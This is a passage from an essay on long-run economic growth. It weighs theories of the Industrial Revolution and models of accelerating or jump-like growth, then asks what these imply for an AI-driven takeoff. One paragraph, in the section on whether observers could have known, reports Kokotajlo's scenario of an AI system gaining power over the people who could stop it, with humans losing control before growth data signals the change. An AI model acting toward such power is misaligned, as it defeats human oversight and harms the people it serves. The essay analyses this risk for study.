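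Bouscasse and colleagues find a corresponding change in the economy as a whole. They estimate that a, which measures the importance of land, fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, so a larger population depressed wages much less than before. This explains the gap between the second and third rows of their results. If land had stayed as important as in 1760, productivity would have had to grow by 16% a decade after 1810 to produce the wages workers actually earned. With land less important, 5% is enough. Population growth also erodes less of the long-run gain in wages when land matters less. In the version with changing days worked, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually multiplies wages by 18 if land is only as important as in 1860, instead of by four.

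Land mattered less because of imports as well as coal. Bouscasse and colleagues infer land's declining importance largely from rents, which rose modestly while population and capital grew fast, but imports from foreign farms would also have held rents down. Pomeranz calculated that by 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres (over 9 million hectares) of extra pasture to replace American cotton, which enslaved people grew, with wool.

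Steam power came too late to explain the early part of the acceleration. Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam contributed almost nothing to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830 and made its largest contribution after 1850. Coal already provided half of all energy in 1700, before Newcomen built his engine, because people burned it to heat homes, boil salt and brew beer.

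Gregory Clark and David Jacks doubted that coal mattered much. In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), they concluded that miners could have expanded output long before 1760 if there had been enough demand, and that owning coal reserves added very little to English incomes. The woodland calculation exaggerates the dependence on coal in one respect, because if fuel had been more expensive, people would have burned less of it and imported more wood from the Baltic. Those adjustments could plausibly have made up for a lack of coal in 1760. That is much harder to believe for 1850, when coal supplied more than ten times as much energy as all other sources combined.

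Without coal, the British economy would have faced a limit that inventions in spinning or weaving could not have removed. But coal alone was not enough to cause industrial acceleration, since ironmasters in Song China burned it and it was abundant in many parts of Europe and Asia.

### High wages and cheap coal

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that people invented machines in Britain because wages there were high by international standards and coal near the mines was extremely cheap. A machine that used coal or capital to save labour could therefore pay for itself in Britain but lose money in France or India. Developing one was expensive, so inventors tried only where they could expect many buyers.

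Allen tested this on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine of the 1760s that let one person spin many threads at once. He estimated that buying one returned about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and lost money in India. England had around 20,000 jennies by 1788, whereas France had about 900. The first steam engines also fit this explanation. They burned so much coal that they were practical mainly for pumping water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Engineers then reduced consumption from around 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour to two or three by the 1840s, which made steam worthwhile in countries with more expensive coal.

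Critics have questioned both Allen's wage figures and his calculation of the jenny's returns. Judy Stephenson found that London building contractors kept part of the daily rates that historians had taken for wages, so labourers earned perhaps 20% to 30% less than Allen thought. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, whom the jenny replaced, earned very little. Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese recalculated the returns on the assumption that spinners would use the jenny to make more yarn rather than work shorter hours, and found that the machine would have been profitable in France too.

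Goldstone adds that London wages are the wrong ones to look at, because the early cotton mills were in Lancashire, the ironworks in the Midlands and the tin mines in Cornwall, where employers paid less. He also notes that the first steam pumps replaced horses, which are capital, not labour, and that later engines saved coal, which seems inconsistent with the idea that engines were adopted because coal was cheap. This last objection is weaker than it sounds. Coal was expensive in Cornwall because it had to come by sea, so mine owners there had good reason to pay for James Watt's more efficient engine.

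Allen's theory explains particular machines well but leaves a lot unexplained. Britain was also early with mass-market pottery, better roads and accurate marine clocks, and none of these was mainly a way to save labour. Goldstone concludes that many conditions had to come together, including scientific culture, skilled artisans, secure profits for inventors and protection from foreign textiles. He may be right, but only one country industrialised first, so nobody can tell which of these conditions were necessary.

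### Why births eventually fell

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), by Oded Galor and David Weil, explains why population growth did not erase the gains in living standards from coal and machinery within a few generations. The paper founded unified growth theory, which tries to explain both Malthusian stagnation and modern growth with a single model.

In the model, parents care about both the number of their children and how much those children will earn. Once a family has enough to live on, it spends a fixed share of its time on raising children:

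children per parent = share of time spent on children / (basic time per child + time spent educating each child)

If parents spend 30% of their time raising children and each child takes 15%, each parent has two children. If education raises the time per child to 20%, each parent has 1.5. But very poor families have to work nearly all the time to feed themselves, so a higher income frees time for more children, as Malthus expected.

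Parents choose education in response to the pace of technical change. A larger population produces more new ideas, so technology improves faster. In a changing economy, schooling becomes more valuable as skills learned from one's parents lose value. At first, rising income has a stronger effect than the demand for schooling, and population grows rapidly. Later, the demand for schooling has the stronger effect, families become smaller, and income per head can grow without population growth absorbing the gains.

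English birth rates fell in the late 1870s, as schooling became common. This was a century after the first cotton mills, so the decline cannot have started the acceleration. The early mills employed large numbers of children, and literacy in England improved little between 1750 and 1800. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a growing demand for education. In France, birth rates began to fall around the time of the Revolution, when the country was still mostly agricultural.

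Goldstone, agreeing with the historian Peter Vries, also objects that long before Britain industrialised, China had far more people and other civilisations had larger educated populations. A theory in which growth accelerates when population passes a threshold does not explain why this happened first on a small island. Galor and Weil were modelling the common sequence of stages, so the objection shows a limit on what their theory can explain rather than an error in it.

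If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, wages could have kept rising without a fall in births. Their 18-fold increase assumes that population keeps responding to income as it did before 1860. Smaller families still sped up growth in income per head, and they mattered more in countries with less coal and more crowded land.

### Britain compared with Holland and Song China

The table shows annual growth rates. The lower figures for eighteenth-century Britain use Goldstone's correction for farming. In the last column, the figures for income per head come from estimates by Crafts and Terence Mills, and those for population come from the British census.

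| | Song China, 980–1020 | Holland, 1540s–1590s | Britain, 1750s–1800s | Britain, 1822–1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.0–1.2% | about 2.3% |
| Population | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | about 1.2% |
| Income per head | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.2–0.4% | 1.0% |
| What happened next to income per head | Fell for a century | Level for about two centuries | Growth sped up | Growth continued |
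| Main growing sectors | Farming in the estimates; iron and trade in other sources | Shipping, trade, fishing and commercial farming | Cotton, iron, coal and transport | Most industries, railways and services |
| Spread of growth to other countries | Little sign of it | Limited | Just beginning | Western Europe and North America |

For its first half-century, the Industrial Revolution was no faster than these earlier episodes. Income per head grew more slowly in Britain than it had in Holland, and slightly more slowly than in Song China, though the Song figures rest on much weaker evidence. The Dutch comparison is uneven because Holland was a single rich province with fewer than half a million people in 1590. After the 1820s Britain grew faster than either, but only a little faster than Holland in income per head. The greater differences were that Britain's population grew twice as fast as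 Holland's had, and that its economic growth did not stop after fifty years.

Dutch growth came largely from a single change in what people did for a living. Goldstone calculates that services rose from 48% of Holland's output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s, while farming fell from 21% to 14%. The economy's structure then hardly changed for two centuries. Britain's economy kept changing, with textile machinery followed by railways, steamships and cheap steel.

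Economists disagree about how broad British progress was at first. Crafts and Knick Harley argued that it was confined to a few industries, chiefly cotton and iron, which explains why famous inventions had so little effect on average income before 1800. Peter Temin replied in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997) that Britain also exported many other manufactures, which it could not have done if those industries had not progressed. On either view, progress was broad by the middle of the nineteenth century.

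The methods were also easier to copy than Holland's position in trade. Amsterdam prospered partly because Antwerp had declined, and the supply of Baltic grain for ships to carry was limited, but a cotton mill in Belgium did not stop one in Manchester from working. Britain tried to keep its advantage by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but artisans and machine designs left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, and the Cockerill family from Lancashire built textile machinery and later steam engines near Liège. Most of Asia and Africa did not industrialise in this period, and Indian spinners lost their markets to British yarn. But across the 18 Western countries that Broadberry and Wallis studied, income per head grew faster on average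 between 1820 and 1870 than in Britain.

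## Did growth speed up steadily or in a few jumps?

In one common view of world economic growth, the Industrial Revolution was the latest part of a process that had been speeding up since people began to farm, because a larger population produces more ideas. In the other, growth stayed slow throughout the farming era and then jumped to a much higher rate. The episodes in Greece, Song China and Holland seem hard to reconcile with the first view, since growth that feeds on itself should not stop.

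### More people, more ideas

Any number of farmers can copy a better plough without using it up, so an idea is worth more in a larger population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of world history on this fact. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of improving technology by a given percentage. If L is population and c is a constant, then:

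growth rate of technology = c × L

Kremer took his other assumption from Malthus. Population adjusts until income per head is back at y*, the level at which births equal deaths. In the equation used earlier, y = A(T/L)^a, income can stay at y* on a fixed amount of land only if technology A grows a times as fast as population. Population therefore grows 1/a times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = (c/a) × L

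If population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. Income in England took a century or more to move halfway back to y*, but that delay hardly matters over ten thousand years.

The result holds only if new ideas don't become harder to find. If each person instead adds a fixed amount to technology, whatever its level, the population growth rate is proportional to L^(1−a), where L is population. With a at 0.5, doubling the population raises its growth rate by only about 41%.

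The table compares the stronger version with Kremer's own population estimates, which Equitable Growth reprinted with DeLong's paper. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.14% |
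| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.06% |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 0.04% |

The theory that more people have more ideas, and so produce faster growth, fits the period since AD 1 fairly well, given that population rose about fifteenfold. Before then, growth was several times faster than the theory implies for such a small population. The growth rate also fell by almost two-thirds after AD 1, even though there were more people to have ideas.

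Kremer also tested his theory by comparing populations that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, but there are very few cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

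### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

Kremer's result is one case of a more general rule for output Y:

growth rate of Y = sY^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. If B is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, as in Kremer's model and in the accelerating case in the first section.

For any B above 0, output becomes infinite at a finite date, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. With B at 0.55, the fraction is 2^−0.55, or about 0.68. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take about 683, 466 and 319 years. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3,150 years. A smaller B only postpones the date:

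years until output is infinite = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At a current growth rate of 0.1% a year, the curve would become infinite in 1,000 years if B is 1, about 1,800 if B is 0.55 and 10,000 if B is 0.1. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade.

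No real economy could reach that point, so the useful question is whether B was above zero for most of history. If it was, growth was speeding up long before the first cotton mills.

### Roodman's alternative histories

Plagues and wars disrupt smooth growth, and the effects last because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added such random shocks to the general rule, along with a constant term for steady losses such as wear and tear. He fitted the model to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Kremer had estimated B at 1.22, but for population instead of output, over a million years ending in 1960.

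In a post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, Roodman plotted twenty alternative histories generated by the fitted model, all starting from the same point in 10,000 BC. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000. The model's median explosion date is 1527, or 2047, give or take 16 years, when it starts from actual output in 2019. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, partly because Roodman fitted the model to the same data.

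Roodman also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data up to a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. With data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 5% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, even though the model by then had data on the earlier surge. If the model were right, three such results in a row would occur among his fourteen test dates only about 1% of the time. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern.

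Roodman still takes accelerating growth seriously, partly for theoretical reasons. Standard growth models produce steady growth by assuming that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. When he let output feed back into every input, the economy almost always shrank or sped up instead. In one pair of simulations, population started at 1 and technology, capital and skills each started at about 0.031. A 0.3% difference in the starting value for those three determined whether the economy exploded around 1800 or stayed poor for good. So even in a model of self-reinforcing growth, an economy can fall back if it starts slightly too low.

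### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson treats history as a few long eras, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He uses DeLong's output series but replaces the population figures from before 10,000 BC with newer ones based partly on genetics. His preferred version has three modes.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it overtook the previous mode |
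|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | (starts about 2 million BC) |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To join an old mode, x, to a new one, y, Hanson used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

world output = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

World growth is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to x^p and y^p. Suppose the new mode is 1% as large as the old one. If p is 1, the formula is a simple sum and the new mode gets a weight of about 1%. Hanson estimated p at 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes the weight almost zero, so growth changes late and suddenly. For the change to industry, he estimated p at 0.094, which makes the weight 39%, so growth starts changing early and the change takes centuries.

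He explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. But such a long transition oddly implies that industry overtook farming only in 2020. Equal weights in that year would mean world output was doubling about every 13 years, but on Roodman's figures its latest doubling took 19.

A simple sum of growth modes needs a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and a final mode with a doubling time of 15 years. Hanson doubts that this extra mode represents anything real. But when fitted only to data up to 1900, this version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth.

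Both versions fit much better than a hyperbola, with average errors of less than 2% compared with 10%. But we would expect a closer fit, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

The largest remaining errors in Hanson's model come from fluctuations that last roughly 500 to 1,500 years, about as long as the rise and fall of Greece or Rome. To explain such episodes, he argues that one part of the economy often grows much faster than the rest, but almost always slows as it runs up against the size of the whole economy. Very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the rest so much that the whole economy speeds up. He suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

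Roodman objects that Hanson's equations don't explain when a new growth mode begins. Taken literally, they imply that industry already existed two million years ago, in amounts too small to notice.

### A fast region in a slow world

World totals can hide a local boom almost completely. Suppose that one region has 5% of world output and grows by 1% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 0.05%. World growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by output:

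0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05% = about 0.1%

As the region's share rises, so does world growth.

| Years since the boom began | Region's share of world output | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.16% |
| 200 | 26% | 0.30% |
| 300 | 47% | 0.50% |
| 400 | 70% | 0.71% |

If the boom ends after a century and the region keeps all its gains, world output is about 8% higher than it would have been, which is well within the margin of error of the medieval figures. After two centuries the difference is still only 28%. Most early episodes ended before then or had growth of less than 1% a year.

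Holland was far too small to noticeably affect world growth. It had less than 0.1% of the world's people in 1590, so even if they were three times as rich as average, its boom added less than 0.005 percentage points a year. Song China was large enough to have a noticeable effect. In Kremer's estimates, world population grew by 0.19% a year in the eleventh century, compared with 0.04% over the previous thousand years, and much of the increase was in China. Growth then slowed in the twelfth century, and world population was slightly smaller in 1400 than in 1200.

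The same arithmetic applies to industries. The economic historian Anton Howes, in the discussion of Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, points out that even a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. He also thinks that every improvement eventually stops adding to growth, as tractors did once every farm had one. Growth then looks steady when improvements come close together and stagnant when they are far apart.

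A sudden change in one place can therefore look gradual in world data. In the table, growth in the region jumps to 1% at once, but world growth takes three centuries to get halfway to that rate. The smooth rise in world growth after 1700 is compatible with a jump in Britain that spread slowly to other countries.

### What can the early figures show?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, investigated whether growth had been accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC, which is most of the farming era, apparently all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

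Garfinkel nevertheless estimated B from the same population data, ending the series at different dates. Using data from 10,000 BC to 1700, he got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes B = 0, or constant growth. The estimate was not clearly above zero until he included data from about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, it was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that point, he again found no evidence of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

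Including the Industrial Revolution does not settle whether growth sped up steadily or in a few jumps, because a single jump also produces a positive B. If growth had been zero until 1700 and 2% a year afterward, the regression would still show that larger populations grew faster.

He also looked at archaeological studies that do not depend on Kremer's sources. Archaeologists radiocarbon-date remains such as bones and charcoal, count how many come from each period, and correct for the loss of older material. More remains should mean more people. Most of the graphs show a large burst of population growth in one region, often followed by a flat or falling population. The archaeologists often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around a burst, population grew at about the rate usually estimated for AD 1 to 1500.

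This pattern looks more like jumps than steady acceleration. However, Garfinkel read it off published graphs without a formal analysis, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the data are useless for this question. People who settle down also leave different kinds of rubbish, so the number of remains could rise faster than the population. His main conclusion was that very little is known, but he also concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

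Christiano accepted much of this criticism of the data. In Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.06% a year from then until 1500. But if the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth was slightly slower in the later period. HYDE's cautious error range for that date is 75%, so the apparent acceleration could easily be a mistake.

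Christiano found the evidence for jumps less convincing. When he generated data from random processes in which growth speeds up continuously, two unrelated exponential curves often fitted a single run well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the underlying process changed. The dates of the bursts also differ from region to region, and he saw no independent reason why each began when it did. Researchers could therefore choose the dividing line after seeing where growth rose.

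Christiano also prefers to measure history in doublings of world output instead of years. In his post *Hyperbolic growth*, based on a later version of DeLong's estimates, successive doublings since AD 1 take about 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. Measured this way, the periods of rapid acceleration around the two revolutions make up about half of history, so neither revolution looks like a rare exception. The thousands of slow years that count heavily in Garfinkel's regressions contain only a few doublings. Measuring in doublings is reasonable if new ideas depend on the size of the economy, but that is the claim in dispute.

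Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value of B. A growth rate proportional to output, with B at 1, is only one form of acceleration, and output explodes with any B above zero. Garfinkel agreed. His own range for the years before 1700 contains both 0 and 0.3, so it neither establishes nor rules out explosive growth. Roodman also wanted a clear statement of how random errors behave, because without one almost any curve can be said to fit. But he thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of them are in the past.

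### A sudden rise without a special cause

Sudden growth need not have a sudden cause. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people invent things by modifying or combining things they already have, as they joined gliders to engines to make aeroplanes. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then:

new goods in a period = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × sets of four)

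P and the α's are fixed and set the chance that an attempt to combine goods yields something worthwhile. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 sets of four, while 100 goods can form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. The number of goods therefore rises very slowly for a long time and then extremely fast, although the process never changes. Better institutions or a new scientific culture could make the takeoff happen sooner, but in this model it happens without them.

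*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a model in which living standards also barely rise for thousands of years and then increase dramatically in less than two centuries. Technology and population grow throughout the flat period, so a sudden rise in income per head is poor evidence that technology suddenly began to improve.

The combinatorial model makes explosive growth likely by assuming that the chance of a combination being useful stays the same as the number of combinations grows. If most new combinations were worthless, progress could slow down instead. Koppl and colleagues matched the model to world output since AD 1, but they took population from historical estimates, so part of the rise in output was already built into the population data. They argue that rulers who seize inventors' gains only delay the takeoff. But the number of goods in their equation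 never falls, so it can't represent an economy that loses techniques and markets, as post-Roman Britain did.

### What do the failed episodes show?

If growth accelerates with the size of the world economy, failed episodes are random ups and downs around a rising trend. Any lasting gain in total output should raise later growth a little. With B at 0.55, a regional boom that left world output 8% higher would raise world growth from 0.05% to about 0.052% a year, a change too small to show up in any historical record.

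The effect should be much larger if each region depends on its own ideas. China's total output nearly tripled between 980 and 1120, so on that assumption its growth rate should have risen by about 80%. Instead, output fell by 40% over the next three centuries. Conquest explains only part of the decline, because income per head was already falling beforehand. China also had about thirty times as many people as Britain when Britain industrialised. These cases count strongly against the idea that growth reliably feeds on itself within one country.

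These cases count less against the worldwide version, because ideas spread between regions. European farmers and craftsmen could use Chinese inventions whatever happened to the Song dynasty. Christiano argues that a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China is small compared with the random variation in Roodman's model, and that China might well have industrialised later by itself. Garfinkel replies that hardly any economic historians think China was on course to do so. Both could be right, because China could have been far from an industrial revolution in 1800 and still have had one by 2300.

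If Hanson is right, episodes within the farming era should come and go without raising the long-run growth rate. The slower growth after AD 1 in Kremer's figures fits this, but those figures could be wrong by enough to reverse the result. Another test is whether the best episodes became faster over time. Total output grew by roughly 0.65% a year in Greece, 0.8% in Song China and 1.5% in Holland, but by only about 0.4% in Spain between 1374 and 1572. The apparent acceleration from Greece to Holland is also weak evidence, because the Greek rate is an average over five centuries while the Dutch rate covers fifty years in one small province, and a short boom in a small place will usually look faster.

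So far, the reliable evidence of acceleration begins only a century or two before the Industrial Revolution, and it fits both a steady speed-up and a few jumps. Better population estimates for several large regions between about 3000 BC and AD 1500 could distinguish the two, if they showed whether average growth rose over that period.

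## What do the earlier episodes imply for a takeoff driven by AI?

If nobody can tell whether past growth sped up steadily or in jumps, extending the curve of world output is a poor way to forecast what AI will do to growth. Individual episodes can still help. They show how easily people could mistake a temporary boom for a lasting one and what has stopped growth before, and they suggest how often booms last.

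### Could people at the time have known?

The table imagines observers who had today's estimates, but only up to their own date. Real people in 1100 or 1650 knew far less.

| Observer | Total output so far | Income per head so far | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1100 | Growing by about 0.8% a year since 980 | Falling since about 1020 | Output soon stopped growing, and was far lower by 1400 |
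| Holland, 1650 | Strong growth for a century, until the 1640s | Level since the 1590s | Holland stayed rich, but its income grew little |
| England, 1650 | More than doubled since 1450, along with population | About the same as in 1400 | Income per head rose by more than half by 1700 |
| Britain, 1750 | Growing slowly | Up 0.23% a year since 1700, after much faster growth | Growth continued, and sped up after 1820 |

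Someone extrapolating total output would have wrongly expected growth to take off in China in 1100 and in Holland in 1650. England looked unremarkable in 1650, and by 1750 its growth had slowed, much as Dutch growth had after the 1590s. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country could acquire all the riches its situation allowed, and he thought Holland was close to that point. Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, just as Britain was starting to escape the trap he described. Coal was already the main source of energy in England and Wales by 1750, but an observer would have had to know that land was about to become less of a limit to see why that mattered.

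In the discussion of his 2020 post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagined a similar observer who watched only world output. This observer would first suspect a new growth mode when the figures for 1700 came in, provided they dismissed the fast growth after 1300 as recovery. His critic replied that British population growth had sped up well before then. Country data do show an earlier change, but only for some countries. In the same Maddison figures, Spain's population growth barely rose, from 0.11% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.13% a year over the next two centuries. Much of the British speed-up was also recovery from the plague, since England had 4.8 million people in 1348 and only slightly more than 5 million in 1650.

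The critic put this in modern terms. If American output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, Kokotajlo's observer would not suspect a new growth mode until the end of the seven years. Kokotajlo added that if a pandemic or an economic crisis had come first, respectable economists might still be calling the growth catch-up in the fifth year.

How long the doubt lasts depends on the size of the change. If yearly growth fluctuates randomly around its average, a rough rule is:

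years needed to detect a change = (2 × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of yearly growth and d is the change in its average, both in percentage points. In the United States, s has been about 2 in recent decades. A rise in average growth from 2% to 2.5% would take about 64 years to detect, and a rise from 2% to 3.5% would take about seven. Growth of 19% a year, which doubles output in four years, would be obvious within a year. The history of false alarms is therefore most relevant to modest accelerations. But even a clear acceleration may end, as Holland's did.

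Kokotajlo's larger worry is that faster growth could come too late to serve as a warning. Deploying new technology widely enough to raise world output might take years, while an AI system might need much less time to gain power over the people who could stop it. In one scenario he considers plausible, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, after humans have lost control.

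### One success in twelve

Twelve of the episodes described so far are Greece, Rome, the Abbasid lands, Song China, Qing China, Europe before 1300, Italy after the Black Death, Spain before 1572, Holland, Sweden, Portugal and England after 1650. Only England's led into modern growth. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

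The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone saw the evidence. One success in twelve gives 2/14, or about 14%. Even if the assumptions are right, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 32%.

The count itself is arbitrary, and small changes to it move the answer a long way.

| What counts | Successes | Trials | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
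| The twelve episodes | 1 | 12 | 14% |
| Leaving out the Abbasid lands, Qing China and Italy, which may not be efflorescences | 1 | 9 | 18% |
| Treating Holland's lasting gain as a success | 2 | 12 | 21% |
| Replacing England with the 18 Western countries that Broadberry and Wallis studied | 18 | 29 | 61% |
| Electricity, the combustion engine and computers in the United States | 0 | 3 | 20% |

The last row covers a different and arguably more relevant question, whether a new technology lastingly raised the growth rate of an economy that was already growing. American income per head has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, and none of the three technologies permanently changed that rate. The rule still gives a higher probability for three failures out of three than for one success in twelve, because with so few cases its estimate mostly reflects its starting assumption.

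The rule also treats the cases as independent, although Holland grew partly at Antwerp's expense and Britain learned from the Dutch. It ignores their order too, and the only success came last, as one would expect if the odds were improving as knowledge accumulated. Conditions have also changed. The Western economies shrank in only 12% of years between 1950 and 2008, so a failed AI boom is now more likely to end in a plateau, like Holland's, than in a collapse like Greece's.

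### Can AI replace population growth?

A more useful question is which causes of the earlier failures could also stop a takeoff driven by AI. In the past, population growth eroded income per head, but it may also have increased the number of people who came up with ideas.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because people in rich countries were having fewer children. Until then, greater wealth had led to more people, and so to more ideas. Alexander suggested that AI could restore this loop, since a society that can turn money into AI researchers no longer needs a rising birth rate.

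Tom Davidson worked this into a full argument for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), where "explosive" meant world output growing by more than 30% a year. A standard equation shows why copying workers would matter so much:

output = A × machines^0.4 × workers^0.6

Doubling the machines alone raises output by 32%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Today investors can buy more machines but not more people. If AI could do everything workers do, investment could double both, and any improvement in productivity, A, would make output more than double. Growth can then accelerate even if improvements get somewhat harder to find.

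In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

Malthusian pressure on income per person looks weak in an AI-driven takeoff, because extra AI workers can raise output without adding to the human population. They also multiply quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months, whereas population growth in medieval England took a century or more to erase half of an income gain.

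Copies of an AI still need chips, electricity and sites, which could limit AI as land limited farmers. Money is another constraint. If spending on AI started at 1% of an economy's output and tripled every year while the economy grew slowly, it would equal the entire output in just over four years. After that, computing capacity could grow rapidly only if chips kept getting cheaper or the economy itself grew much faster.

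The historical evidence for Alexander's loop is poor, since population figures before 1700 are consistent with no acceleration. But Davidson's argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all human work, including research, not on whether the loop worked in antiquity.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI runs into the same problem, its help with research could just keep progress at the old rate.

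Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether AI speeds up AI research enough to overcome this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1

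The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computing power to reach a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The estimate for the last term is about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

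Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point from two of Anthropic's AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

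Different assumptions could move this result in either direction. The same paper cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, which AI would already have passed. The average over 16 points may also understate the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it was about 19% a point. But research also needs computing power for experiments. If human labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 59%, or 3% a point.

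Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, called the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for the research organisation METR and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Other evidence of AI's contribution is no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that merged lines of code per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but this need not produce a proportional increase in discoveries.

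AI progress could continue even if the condition were not met, because companies can keep adding chips and researchers, and revenue from better models pays for more of both. But growth would then depend on those inputs and could slow when companies added them more slowly.

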